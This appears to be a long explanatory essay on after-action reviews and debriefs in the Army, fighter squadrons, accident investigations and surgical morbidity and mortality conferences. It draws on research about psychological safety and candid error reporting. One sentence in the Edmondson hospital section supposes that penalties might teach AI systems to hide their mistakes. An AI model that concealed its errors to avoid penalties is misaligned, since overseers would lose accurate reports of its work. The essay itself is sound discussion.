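The reviews often improved near the end, when the unit listed what to sustain and what to fix. This worked best when the lowest-ranking soldiers spoke first. Drivers and gunners all had something to say, but when senior leaders began, they tended to raise the points that others might have offered. The best reviews also tended to have two facilitators who felt free to interrupt each other.

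Salter and Klein's study shows what goes wrong in reviews, but not how often these problems occur or how much they matter. They did not count how often each rule was broken, because a single review could be good in one part and poor in another. They also had no say in which tapes they received, and they did not follow the units to see whether those with better reviews later fought better.

In 1987 Downs, Johnson and Fallesen analysed six taped reviews of command groups training on a battle simulation, and counted 1,959 comments and 354 questions, or about 5.5 comments for every question. Participation was greatest where the leader asked the most questions, although questions may also be easier to ask in a talkative group. In a later analysis of taped platoon and company reviews from the Army's training centres, only 25% showed high participation.

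Inexperience does not seem to explain the lecturing. Salter and Klein saw no obvious difference between veterans and novices, though they had to judge experience mainly by rank. New facilitators at Fort Polk took a three-day course with one 80-minute class on reviews, then learned by watching a colleague who might not do it well. They received little feedback once they were running their own reviews.

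Time may also be part of the problem. Salter and Klein drew up a rating scale for reviews, covering 23 aspects of the facilitator's performance. Its suggested times for the parts of the meeting add up to nearly two hours, about twice what the Army allows for a company. Facilitators who have an hour and feel obliged to finish a set of slides have a reason not to wait for a shy gunner to speak.

### The new training circular

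The U.S. Army has since modified its definition of the after-action review in its field manual *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), which also gives the subject an appendix. In 2025 it published a full guide, Training Circular 7-0.1. According to the Army, the circular keeps the sequence of planning, preparing, conducting and following up, and soldiers still discover for themselves how to do better.

The changes are mostly in how the Army uses the results. The circular explains how to hold reviews in lane training, in which a unit repeats a task until it reaches the standard, so that soldiers can apply each discussion on the next attempt. It also covers quick reviews in combat and stresses recording lessons for other units to use. According to the U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026), commanders take what they learn from a review into their regular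 training meetings. There they decide whether the unit has reached the proficiency they wanted or must repeat the event, using written outlines of each task as the standard. This makes a unit less likely to agree on a remedy and then forget it.

The circular also covers how to select, train and certify evaluators, which might help reduce the lecturing at Fort Polk. But most facilitators there already knew the rules, so Salter and Klein expected more from supervised practice. They recommended that senior observer-controllers drop in unannounced for five or ten minutes and afterward tell the facilitator what they had seen.

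## What do fighter squadrons learn from post-flight debriefs?

Fighter crews debrief to find out what happened in the air, trace errors to their causes and decide how to fly next time. They have better records than the platoons at Fort Polk, because cockpit cameras capture much of what each crew did, and far more practice at debriefing, because they review almost every flight. One disadvantage is that in some air forces the whole squadron sees a crew's mistakes.

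Ron, Lipshitz and Popper (2006), in *How Organizations Learn*, studied post-flight debriefs in an Israeli F-16 squadron. They watched some of the debriefs and interviewed 13 pilots and navigators, about 30% of the aircrew, for one to two hours each.

### A flying day in an Israeli squadron

The day begins with a 30-minute briefing, which sometimes includes lessons from past missions. The crews then split into formations, groups of aircraft that fly together, and each formation's leader goes over the plan. The squadron does not choose these leaders by rank, so a fairly junior pilot may lead a senior one and later run the review of that pilot's flying.

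A flight usually lasts 30 to 60 minutes. The formation then spends 45 minutes reviewing it with the cockpit video. Crews go through this cycle two or three times on a typical training day, and occasionally once more at night. At the end of the day, the squadron commander, a deputy or a veteran formation leader runs an hour-long review for all the aircrew and some of the support staff. Reviews take up 40 to 50% of flying days, though less in wartime, when crews have more work and need longer rests.

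In the formation review, crews study each pilot's video for errors, their causes and what the pilot could have done instead. The daily review focuses more on whether the missions succeeded and how well each formation worked together. It also covers errors that are common, dangerous or serious enough to need discipline. The pilots themselves pick the films the whole squadron watches.

### What the squadron gets from its reviews

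Ron and colleagues identified 16 functions of the reviews and sorted them into three groups: learning, social control and psychological.

To learn from a sortie, crews first reconstruct it. One interviewee estimated that without video they would miss about 40% of what happened. Even with video, each pilot knows only part of what happened, so the members of a formation compare what they saw. Colleagues may also catch an error that the pilot missed or misinterpreted. The soldiers Marshall questioned at Makin pooled their memories in much the same way, but had no film to check them against.

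A deputy commander told the researchers that the squadron also adds useful remarks from the daily review directly to its standing instructions. After a near accident, a special unit at air force headquarters holds its own review, then sends a video and the lessons to every squadron they concern. Ron and colleagues contrast this with a case from Edwin Hutchins's book *Cognition in the Wild*. When a ship lost power, two members of its navigation team worked out a new routine and brought the ship safely into port. Nobody recorded the routine, so the navy lost it when the two of them left. One interviewee said that certain pilots use nothing they hear in a review, so the squadron loses some lessons too.

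Ron and colleagues use "social control" to mean the ways in which commanders and colleagues use reviews to influence how a pilot behaves. Pilots fly alone or in pairs, and few people attend a formation review, so the squadron commander said that the daily review is when everyone can see how everyone else performed. He said it also helps him decide whom to send on which mission. Commanders also use the daily review to communicate their intent, either by explaining goals and policies or through their own behaviour. This intent is broader than the commander's intent in an Army order, which covers a single operation. Communicating it may be especially useful for reservists and others who serve only part time. But a commander who explains a policy to a full room does not find out how each person understood it. Having Army commanders restate their own plans had the same weakness.

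Pilots get so used to reviewing their work that some do it outside flying too. One had learned to surf as a child by just falling off and trying again, but when learning to ski as an experienced pilot, stopped after each fall to work out why it had happened.

The psychological functions of debriefs include comparing oneself with others, receiving praise in public, feeling part of the squadron and getting used to criticism. One interviewee likened the daily review to a tribe gathering around a campfire. This part of the analysis is the weakest because the interviewees said less about these effects and the researchers had to infer more. Ron and colleagues also gave 24 flight-school instructors a questionnaire about the study's main conclusions, with each instructor answering half of it. The instructors generally agreed, except with items suggesting that reviews meet basic psychological needs.

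Their agreement suggests that other Israeli combat pilots would recognise the description, but it doesn't show that reviews improve flying. The interviewees firmly believed that they do, but the study covered one squadron and had no control group that reviewed its flights less often or differently. All 13 interviewees were volunteers chosen in consultation with the commander, and they included him and his two deputies, who run many of the daily reviews. The researchers picked the squadron partly because they expected its commander to cooperate. The Israeli air force also has its pick of the country's recruits, and many of those it selects do not finish training, so those who do might fly well under many kinds of review.

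### How the US Air Force traces an error to its cause

The Israeli crews summed up their reviews in three questions: what happened, what went wrong, and how to do better next time. US Air Force pilots follow a more formal procedure, based on objectives that they set before the flight. Martin and Perry, in *Fighter Feedback*, a military lawyer and an F-15 pilot, describe how crews meet about an hour after the sortie, once they have studied their own tapes and flight data. The flight lead, the pilot in charge of the formation, then takes them through these steps:

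1. Reconstruct the flight. The crews combine their recordings and recollections to establish who was where, who said what over the radio and who fired. As Roth and Gogalniceanu (2026), in *The Fighter Pilot Debrief*, point out, each aircraft was in a different place and its crew may have heard different radio frequencies.
2. Choose the focal points, which are the errors that cost the flight an objective. Martin and Perry also include errors that a better opponent could have exploited. Causey (2020), who recommends the method to Air Force planners, warns that a leader who lists every minor error can browbeat people until they stop learning.
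3. List the contributing factors. Eaves, in *The Art of the Debrief, Part 2*, tells the leader to write everything that might have led to each focal point on a whiteboard, then cross out whatever did not. When the problem is communication, the group asks both what the speaker meant to say and what the listener thought they heard.
4. Identify the root cause, the factor without which the error would probably not have happened. Eaves advises that this is usually the earliest one, because the others often follow from it.
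5. Agree on a lesson, which joins the error to a correction that the pilot can make on the next flight.

Martin and Perry give the example of a practice dogfight in which the attacker tries to keep a position of advantage. When the defender makes a first "jink", a sudden move to avoid being shot, the attacker does not respond and loses the advantage. The flight lead makes this a focal point of the debrief, states the error plainly and checks that the attacker agrees it was one. The lead then asks open questions about what the attacker saw and thought at the time, even if the lead already has a theory. The answers could point to a mistake of perception, decision or execution, each with a different lesson.

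| What the attacker might report | Kind of error | Possible lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Was looking at the instruments and saw the jink late | Perception | Keep watching the opponent when close enough to fire |
| Saw the jink in time but kept trying for the shot | Decision | Give up the shot once the opponent starts to turn |
| Decided to follow the defender but turned too late or too gently | Execution | Practise the turn |

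The flight data might look much the same in each case, because they show only that the defender turned and the attacker did not follow. The group needs the pilot's own account to learn the reason, as with the Army commander who misunderstood an order. According to Causey, most debrief leaders have trouble here because they assume a cause and then correct it. In this example, a leader who assumed poor execution might have the pilot practise a turn he or she could already fly.

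Suppose the attacker had also closed in too fast, leaving little time to see the jink or react. Under Eaves's rule, the excess speed would be the root cause, and the pilot should work on the approach. But the group could trace the mistake further back, to a briefing that never mentioned closing speed or to the pilot's earlier training, and Eaves does not say where to stop. In *La culture juste chez des pilotes de chasse, conséquences sur leurs apprentissages* (2024), a study of Swiss fighter pilots, Barras, Schwarz and Mühlethaler argue that serious accidents usually come from several causes that add to or amplify one another. A single root cause gives a pilot something definite to work on the next day, but a squadron that looked no further might never correct its briefings.

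Debriefing a fighter sortie can take much longer than flying it. Martin and Perry write that a 50-minute sortie with only six to ten minutes of fighting may need a debrief of more than four hours. Roth and Gogalniceanu describe pilots spending half an hour on a one-minute fight, examining four to six seconds at a time. The Army allows about an hour for a whole company's review. Roth and Gogalniceanu recommend concentrating on two or three big lessons when the team is tired.

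They also ask whether the team carried out its plan and, if so, whether the plan worked. These questions separate a bad plan from a good plan that the crews flew badly, which the Israeli crews' three questions do not. Causey and Roth and Gogalniceanu also include a question about what went right. *After-event reviews* provides some support for this. In its experiment, soldiers who discussed both successes and failures after navigation exercises improved more than those who discussed only failures.

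Roth and Gogalniceanu say that after a debrief everyone on the team should understand the original intent, the outcome, how others saw the fight and why it departed from the plan. That is close to a shared mental model, but they describe good practice and did not measure it. Ron and colleagues did not compare pilots' accounts before and after a review, so neither source shows how often crews reach this understanding.

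### Flying for the review

The Israeli interviewees said that pilots learn to "fly the post-flight review", meaning they fly in a way that will look good in it. One explained that a pilot who makes a bad mistake immediately pictures the humiliation of everyone seeing it that evening. At the review, the pilot has to explain the mistake to the rest of the squadron, not just apologize or make excuses. If the mistake broke a safety rule, the commander may reprimand the pilot in front of them.

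Pilots fly better when they know the squadron will watch the recording, provided the squadron cares about what matters in combat and the recording shows it. A pilot who stays above the minimum altitude because others will see the tape is as safe as one who does so out of conviction. Video also makes it harder to look good by telling a good story. One interviewee said that in flight school, an instructor cuts off a cadet's stories and asks why the cadet failed.

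One interviewee warned that if the audience judges mainly by results, competitive pilots will do anything to succeed, regardless of procedures and doctrine. A pilot who won a practice fight by diving below the altitude limit would be praised in such a review unless someone asked how the pilot had won. Reviews that examine how a pilot flew make such behaviour less likely. But they might also lead a pilot who wants a recording without mistakes to avoid a difficult manoeuvre that the training was meant to teach, leaving the squadron with no error to discuss. Ron and colleagues do not report that this happened, although pilots might be unlikely to mention it.

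The squadron commander told the researchers that pilots would stop disclosing errors if he fined them for every one, but would conclude that "anything goes" if he never disciplined anyone. He gave no rule for deciding when to discipline. Pilots thought the formation reviews were better for learning than the daily review because they were smaller and more relaxed. The daily review still helped keep pilots honest in the formation reviews, because a pilot who glossed over an error in the afternoon might have to answer for it in front of everyone that evening.

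American debriefs tend to be more private. Martin and Perry discourage unnecessary attendees because many pilots learn badly when surrounded by friends or when they know their commander is watching. Usually only those who flew the sortie attend, although younger pilots may sit in to learn. Anyone in the room can criticise anyone else, whatever their rank, but errors are not automatically shared with the rest of the squadron.

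For *Le briefing-débriefing*, Barbaroux and Godé (2016) interviewed French aircrew from fighter, transport, training and display squadrons and watched seven debriefs. They found that criticism was public and usually harsh, and that pilots could face sanctions for failures such as poor decisions or ignoring safety procedures. The crews still said debriefs helped individuals and teams improve.

In the Swiss study, one of the four pilots interviewed said he did not learn well when stressed. Another preferred instructors who asked why he had made an error to those who only listed his faults. The pilots' wing commander had invited them to take part, so they may have been reluctant to complain. The pilots also said they learned from errors their colleagues admitted, because nobody has time to make every mistake themselves. This is the best argument for some public exposure of errors, but a squadron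 could share the lesson without making the pilot defend the error in front of everyone.

Ron and colleagues give more weight to selection, long training, acquired resilience and shared values, such as honesty about errors, in explaining why the Israeli pilots endured this criticism. They doubt that the reason was psychological safety, the feeling that one can admit errors without punishment or ridicule. They also caution that the squadron is an unusual case because it has a narrow technical focus and its tasks resemble rehearsals. An organisation that copied the public criticism without the selection and training might lead people to hide their mistakes.

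### Reviews after fatal accidents

*Discerning the quality of organizational learning* (2004), a study that Lipshitz and Popper also took part in, compared two successful and two unsuccessful accident reviews in an elite Israeli combat unit. A Hebrew article by Ben-Horin, Lipshitz and Popper, *What Are the Factors That Affect the Quality of Organisational Learning?*, describes what appear to be the same four cases in more detail. All four were training accidents that killed or seriously injured soldiers, and they happened over nine years. The researchers interviewed 26 commanders and studied the records of each review.

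The unit's officers nominated the cases as examples of good or bad learning, so hindsight may have affected what the interviewees remembered. The researchers also treated lasting lessons both as the test of a successful review and as one of the main factors in its success, which is partly circular. The cases are still useful as descriptions of how a review can go wrong.

All four reviews took place under pressure to act quickly. In the successful ones, commanders collected the facts before analysing them and making decisions. They immediately made only the decisions needed for training to continue, discussed the rest later and sometimes reopened their early decisions. In the unsuccessful reviews, commanders collected facts, analysed them and made decisions all at the same time, and had often reached their conclusions by the end of the unit's own first debrief.

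Commanders in the successful cases also supported the people involved, even when they condemned or punished what someone had done. They promised an objective investigation and did not let the unit ostracise anyone. The records show that soldiers gave short, defensive answers when they felt a review was meant to find culprits, even though the unit valued honesty. Where commanders did not give this support, officers at various levels sometimes avoided risks later, in training and even in combat. This resembles a pilot avoiding hard manoeuvres to keep a clean tape, but the consequences are more serious.

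The head of the corps appointed a committee from outside the unit to investigate each accident, and the committee worked for three to ten days. Soldiers were less willing to adopt its conclusions if they thought its members were biased or did not know the unit's specialised work.

Every review produced new written instructions. After unsuccessful reviews, soldiers distrusted the new procedures and eventually stopped following them. Soldiers were especially likely to ignore rules they did not believe in when they were alone or unsupervised. In the successful cases, commanders involved soldiers in working out the lessons and kept checking afterward that the unit was applying them.

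## What makes people speak candidly in a review?

People speak candidly in a review when they expect that admitting a mistake will do them little harm. Soldiers in the Israeli accident reviews held back when they feared blame. Leaders try to prevent this by admitting their own errors, setting ground rules and keeping reviews separate from discipline. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but mostly in ordinary workplaces rather than in debriefs.

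### Why an admission is costly

The person who admits an error bears the risk, while the group gets most of the benefit. Suppose the leader of the late tank platoon had misread the map. Admitting it would help the company plan better, but could make the leader look incompetent. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, points out that the people listening may also influence promotions, pay and assignments. She adds that people who worry about how they look easily ignore how their silence harms the team.

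*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies of performance appraisal, with a total sample of 57,775, in which experimenters varied the purpose of the ratings. Raters gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher when the scores would affect matters such as pay or promotion than when they were for research or employee development. That difference would lift an average employee's score above those of roughly 63% of colleagues. Raters may inflate scores to avoid delivering bad news or to get someone a raise.

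Raters were more generous when their ratings could affect the person being rated. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in real organisations but only 0.09 in laboratories, where the ratings had little or no consequence for anyone. The laboratory figure comes from six studies, and results varied so widely that in some settings the effect might disappear or reverse. The studies also measured how generous raters were, not whether anyone hid a mistake. Still, the raters softened their judgements because of what might happen to somebody else, and a soldier whose own career is at stake has a stronger reason to be careful.

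### Why better-led units reported more errors

Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. She expected the units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied.

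The units that rated their nurse managers most highly had more detected errors. The table shows the correlations between error rates and two ratings of the nurse manager. A correlation of 1 would mean the units ranked in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

| Errors counted | Correlation with the manager's coaching | Correlation with the manager's direction-setting |
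|---|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Errors known only because someone volunteered them | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Errors that chart review also found | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.41 (not significant) |

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The gap between the last two rows supports this, because leadership quality should matter most for errors that investigators could not have found themselves. Nobody had a reason to hide harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, and these showed no relationship with leadership.

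A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

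Eight units is a small sample, and a direct survey measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation of 0.55 and was not statistically significant. Edmondson could not separate the errors that staff made from those that came to light, so she could not tell whether the open units made fewer. Counting the faults that units admit in their reviews has the same problem, because a battalion that lists many faults may be more honest than its neighbour. If commanders punished units for long lists, the units would learn to list fewer faults, and penalties might teach AI systems to hide things too.

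In a 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. She asked about psychological safety, which she defined as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as asking for help or admitting an error. Members responded to statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also described their team's learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. Separately, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated its quality and how the teams learned.

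Psychological safety and learning behaviour had a correlation of 0.80 when team members rated both. People who like their team may rate it highly on everything, so the correlation of 0.60 between safety and outside managers' ratings of learning is better evidence. Teams that reported more learning behaviour also got better performance ratings from the outsiders. Once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, as we would expect if safety helps only by getting people to ask questions, admit mistakes and experiment.

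The survey measured teams at only one point in time, so teams may feel safe partly because they are doing well and have less to confess. How long a team had worked together made no significant difference to how safe it felt once Edmondson allowed for its leader's coaching and the support it received. A researcher quoted in *Years together don't make speaking up easier*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, likewise says that what matters is how a team uses its time together.

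### What leaders can do

Many later studies have linked psychological safety to learning, innovation and performance, and Frazier and colleagues reviewed such correlations in a 2017 meta-analysis. To find out what creates psychological safety, though, researchers have to change how some leaders behave and compare the results.

Fighter pilots believe the leader of a debrief should be the first to criticize their own performance. Roth and Gogalniceanu write that leaders should "spare no criticism of themselves", because others then volunteer mistakes that might have gone unnoticed. Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, tested a similar idea by randomly assigning some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for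 feedback had not.

Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees two years after the experiment to find out why. Employees had noticed that some leaders who asked for feedback became defensive or did nothing with the answers. Leaders who shared criticism they had received had publicly committed to keep doing so, and their employees became franker in return. These leaders kept their reputation for competence.

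This supports the pilots' custom, although repeating someone else's criticism of you is easier than telling a formation that you led it into a trap that morning. The experiment also measured how safe people felt, not how many errors they disclosed. The result for asking raises doubts about the Army's method, in which facilitators are supposed to draw soldiers out with questions. Open questions may get soldiers talking in one review, but soldiers who never see anything change have little reason to keep answering. The Army's rule that someone must be responsible for each change may therefore also help keep people candid.

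*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a larger trial, run in 2021 with about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. One group received emails and a one-page guide encouraging weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as a person. A second group was also encouraged to hold weekly one-to-one meetings, but its guide was about removing obstacles to the employee's work. A control group was told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

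After six weeks, psychological safety had risen by 2.2% in teams whose managers were encouraged to discuss personal needs. The gain from discussing work was smaller and not statistically significant. The 2.2% effect is small, but the managers had received only a few emails, which they could ignore. The gain was limited to the team, and employees did not feel any more able to speak their minds in the company at large. The 2025 version of *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* reports that discussing tasks helped only where safety was already moderate.

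An after-action review is a meeting about a task, and holding such meetings may not be enough to make a frightened unit candid. Its leader may first have to earn some trust outside the reviews. A unit with moderate trust could build more through the reviews themselves.

These experiments did not test ground rules such as setting rank aside during the review. The reviews at Fort Polk showed that facilitators can know the rules and still break them, so a rule about rank probably works only if soldiers see their leaders follow it. The appraisal experiments indirectly support keeping reviews out of personnel decisions, but they compared ratings, not discussions.

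### Can people feel too safe?

Some researchers think that advocates of psychological safety neglect accountability. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023), Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli report that moderate psychological safety was associated with better performance of routine duties, and very high levels with worse performance. They found that collective accountability, a sense of shared responsibility for results, could reduce the harm. Their five studies covered employees of knowledge-based companies, hospital nurses, a biomedical start-up setting, 82 work units and a retail chain.

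In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli suggests that people who feel very safe may believe poor work has no serious consequences, or may concentrate on the few creative parts of their job and neglect the routine ones. Cappelli's example is a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol for giving medicine every time and not experiment with it.

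The practitioner group Psych Safety, which favours psychological safety, has criticised *The Limits of Psychological Safety* since 2023. In its commentary, updated in November 2026, the group argues that the evidence that performance declines at high levels of safety is very thin. Eldor and colleagues estimated how performance changes with each small increase in safety. In the three studies that give a figure, performance began to fall only at the 97th percentile of safety or above, which would be at most nine people in a sample of 300. Between the average and that point, more safety went with better performance. Further checks that should have shown a rise followed by a fall pointed the opposite way for six of the seven outcomes.

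The commentary considers the study of shops the strongest, because its measures of service and revenue came from outside the shops. Where accountability was low, shops with more psychological safety had worse service and productivity. The group concludes that the paper neither establishes nor rules out a decline in performance at high levels of psychological safety. The group has a stake in the question, but its objections are specific enough to take seriously. The shop result is still a reason not to treat psychological safety as a substitute for standards.

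*When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 New York City schools over three years. Psychological safety did not improve a school's results by itself, and the best results came from relatively low safety combined with a strong sense of accountability. Psych Safety, in its notes on the paper, points out that "low" here meant 2.6 on a four-point scale, so the schools were not especially fearful. The outcome was whether a school met a federal target based on test scores. Teachers also work largely alone, whereas a tank platoon that keeps quiet about a delay can get another platoon destroyed.

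The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Eldor and colleagues write that psychological safety does not imply that employees should escape accountability for poor work. Edmondson said in 1999 that she did not mean permissiveness by psychological safety, and that highly routine teams might lose efficiency by spending time on learning. The NeuroLeadership Institute's *Psychological Safety and Accountability* (2024), which reports a conversation with her, describes safety and accountability as working "hand in hand".

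In Cappelli's example, the hospital wants the nurse to follow the protocol exactly and to report any lapse at once. The studies by Eldor and colleagues measured how well people did their work, which is weak evidence of whether they would report a lapse. A review can likewise hold people to a standard while making it safe for them to admit they missed it.

Leaders can also hold people accountable for giving a truthful account. Jawahar and Williams cite research suggesting that raters are less lenient when they have to answer for their ratings. The Israeli squadron's daily review put similar pressure on pilots, although it also encouraged them to fly with the review in mind.

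### Confidentiality after an accident

After a serious accident, a leader's assurances may not be enough to get candid testimony from witnesses who could end up in court or lose their careers. The US Air Force therefore gives some testimony formal protection, known as "safety privilege", and investigates causes separately from fault.

According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations*, a safety board may promise witnesses confidentiality and discuss causes without having to meet a heavy burden of proof. Its report has two parts. The first contains only facts and goes to a separate legal board, which includes it in a public report. The second contains the confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations. The Air Force may use this second part only to prevent accidents, and does not give it to the legal board or release it outside the service.

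The Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) also forbids commanders to use a safety report when deciding whether to open a legal investigation. A criminal investigation, however, takes precedence until investigators have ruled out a crime as a possible cause. The privilege protects what a witness tells the safety board, but the legal board can still hold people responsible, including the witness, based on the facts it receives and any others it finds.

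According to the Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), witnesses in civilian investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board have no such privilege, and the relevant parts of their testimony enter the public record. Courts cannot use the board's report or its finding of cause as evidence, but newspapers may still report a pilot's admission of a mistake. The public record does, however, let other airlines and manufacturers learn from the whole investigation.

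The Air Force encourages candour by restricting who can see a review's findings, but this also limits who can learn from them. For many years it briefed aircrew every quarter on the privileged findings but did not require the same briefings for maintainers. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) calls the briefings a proven way to prevent accidents and argues that every maintainer should have this information. The Air Force has since begun to share the findings with maintainers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* describes a new annual training course, after which maintainers must sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn.

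## What have morbidity and mortality conferences achieved?

A morbidity and mortality conference is a regular meeting where clinicians discuss patients who died or suffered complications. Hospitals have held them for about a century, and US specialist training programmes must now do so. The conferences have given surgeons a routine for discussing errors in front of colleagues, and some have led hospitals to change their procedures. There is much less evidence that they make patients safer, partly because researchers have usually asked clinicians for their opinions of the meetings and seldom measured what happened to patients.

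### From Codman's cards to a training requirement

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in the early twentieth century, thought that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. *Error in Medicine* (Liu, 2005) describes how he kept cards recording each patient's history and outcome, and used them to classify the errors behind bad results. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review of Codman's book, lists the questions he asked about each case. What was the matter, and did the doctors find out beforehand? Did the patient get entirely well? If not, was the surgeon, the disease or the patient at fault, and how could the hospital prevent similar failures? The reviewer thought that a chief of surgery could go through the week's cards for 50 to 100 beds in an hour, noting the probable cause of each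 failure.

Codman also wanted hospitals to promote surgeons on their results instead of their seniority. Massachusetts General refused to adopt his system, and he gave up his last post there in 1914. He published summaries of 270 cases from his own small hospital, including his errors in diagnosis, technique and judgement. A reviewer knew of no other hospital that had dared to do this. Codman used the same record to learn from failures and to judge surgeons, two purposes that the Army later tried to keep separate.

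His ideas influenced the standards that the American College of Surgeons issued for hospitals in 1916. According to Liu, anaesthetists laid the framework for the conference. In 1935 a group in Philadelphia formed the Anesthesia Mortality Committee to discuss deaths related to anaesthesia, especially where they suspected an error. A later committee in Baltimore reviewed 1,024 deaths after surgery between 1953 and 1959. Phillips, Frazier and colleagues (1960) reported in *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* that anaesthesia was the principal cause of 6.3% of them and contributed to another 12.9%. Deaths from anaesthesia have since fallen sharply. Liu links this to systematic review of errors, but drugs and monitoring equipment also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reviews contributed.

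Since 1983 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US specialist training, has required programmes to hold morbidity and mortality conferences. According to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), surgical programmes must discuss all deaths and complications every week, while internal medicine has no similar requirement.

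### One case, two conferences

Suppose surgeons remove part of a patient's bowel and join the ends. On the second night, a nurse notices a fever and a rising pulse and calls the resident, a doctor in specialist training who is covering four wards. The resident orders fluids but forgets to mention the call at the morning handover. A day later, the surgeons discover that the join has leaked, and the patient needs a second operation.

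The table compares how two hospitals might review this case. The traditional session follows the practice of the surgical training programme at the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC), with some invented details. The structured session combines features that several hospitals have adopted, as described in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023).

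| | Traditional session | Structured session |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of case | The surgical service reports all of the week's deaths and complications | A safety specialist picks the case because it may reveal a problem with how the hospital works |
| Preparation | The resident gathers X-rays and reads the literature | The clinical team and a safety specialist reconstruct the events and look for causes |
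| Presenter | The resident | The resident, using a standard format |
| Audience | Surgeons and their trainees | Surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and managers |
| Typical questions | Why didn't you suspect a leak? What does the literature recommend? | What did each person know that night? Why did the nurse's warning not reach the surgeon? |
| Written record | The complication and who attended | Causes, agreed changes, and a person and deadline for each |
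| Follow-up | Each doctor decides what to do differently | A coordinator checks the changes and reports back at the next meeting |

At the traditional session, the resident and others in the room may learn to suspect a leak sooner. But if the nurse is absent, nobody can ask her whether she thought of calling someone more senior, and the next resident to cover four wards may make the same mistake. The structured session is more likely to produce a new rule for handovers, but it takes far more preparation. Some hospitals in the review by Samost-Williams and colleagues held structured sessions only every two or three months, and some discussed just one or two cases at each. A surgical department that replaced its weekly meeting with such sessions would no longer discuss most of its complications.

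Many conferences mix the two. *Best Practices for Morbidity and Mortality Conferences for Obstetrics and Gynecology Departments* (Kremer and Nunziato, 2022) notes that nearly all institutions hold them but that their structure varies widely.

### What people said at the conferences

In the best-known study of the conferences, residents trained as observers attended them at four teaching hospitals in the San Francisco area from July 2000 to April 2001. For each case, they judged whether the patient had suffered an adverse event and whether an error had caused it, and noted how the group discussed it. The table combines figures from *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) and UCSF's account of the study.

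| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences observed | 66 | 85 |
| Cases presented | 100 | 232 |
| Time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time in audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37 (37%) | 166 (72%) |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18 (18%) | 98 (42%) |
| Such errors that the group discussed as errors | 10 (48%) | 85 (77%) |
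| Errors that the group attributed to a particular cause | 8 of 21 (38%) | 88 of 112 (79%) |

Someone who attended for a year would hear about 44 discussions of errors in surgery but only seven in internal medicine. Invited speakers took up 43.1% of the time in internal medicine and none in surgery, so the internal medicine residents spent much of the meeting listening, as soldiers did at an umpire's critique. Four of the ten errors that the internal medicine groups discussed involved someone from another specialty, such as a radiologist or a surgeon, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but people may well find it easier to discuss other people's mistakes.

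The researchers suggested that the weekly rule for surgeons might explain many of these differences. A department that must present every complication will present more errors, whatever its attitude to them. The rule doesn't so easily explain why surgeons were also more likely to call an error an error when one came up. Even in surgery, discussion leaders seldom used explicit language about error and seldom admitted making one. They may have missed a chance to make others more candid, as the experiment on leaders who shared criticism of themselves suggests.

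The study covered one region more than 25 years ago and recorded what people said, without checking whether they later practised differently. When it was published, Robert Wachter, then chief of medical service at UCSF Medical Center, said the conferences had already adopted many of the changes its authors favoured.

A conference also can't discuss complications that nobody reports. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery* (Slater, Sekhon et al., 2020) cites a comparison at Massachusetts General, the hospital that had rejected Codman's system. The hospital's conference recorded deaths in 0.9% of cases and complications in 6.4%. A national surgical registry, which follows patients for 30 days and uses standard definitions, recorded 1.9% and 28.9%. Surgeons may have failed to report some cases for fear of punishment, and others because the patient had moved to another doctor's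 care or had a problem that was not mainly surgical. The registry provides a ground truth for the conference, as laser data does for an Army review, but it leaves out patients who never had an operation.

### Did redesigned conferences help patients?

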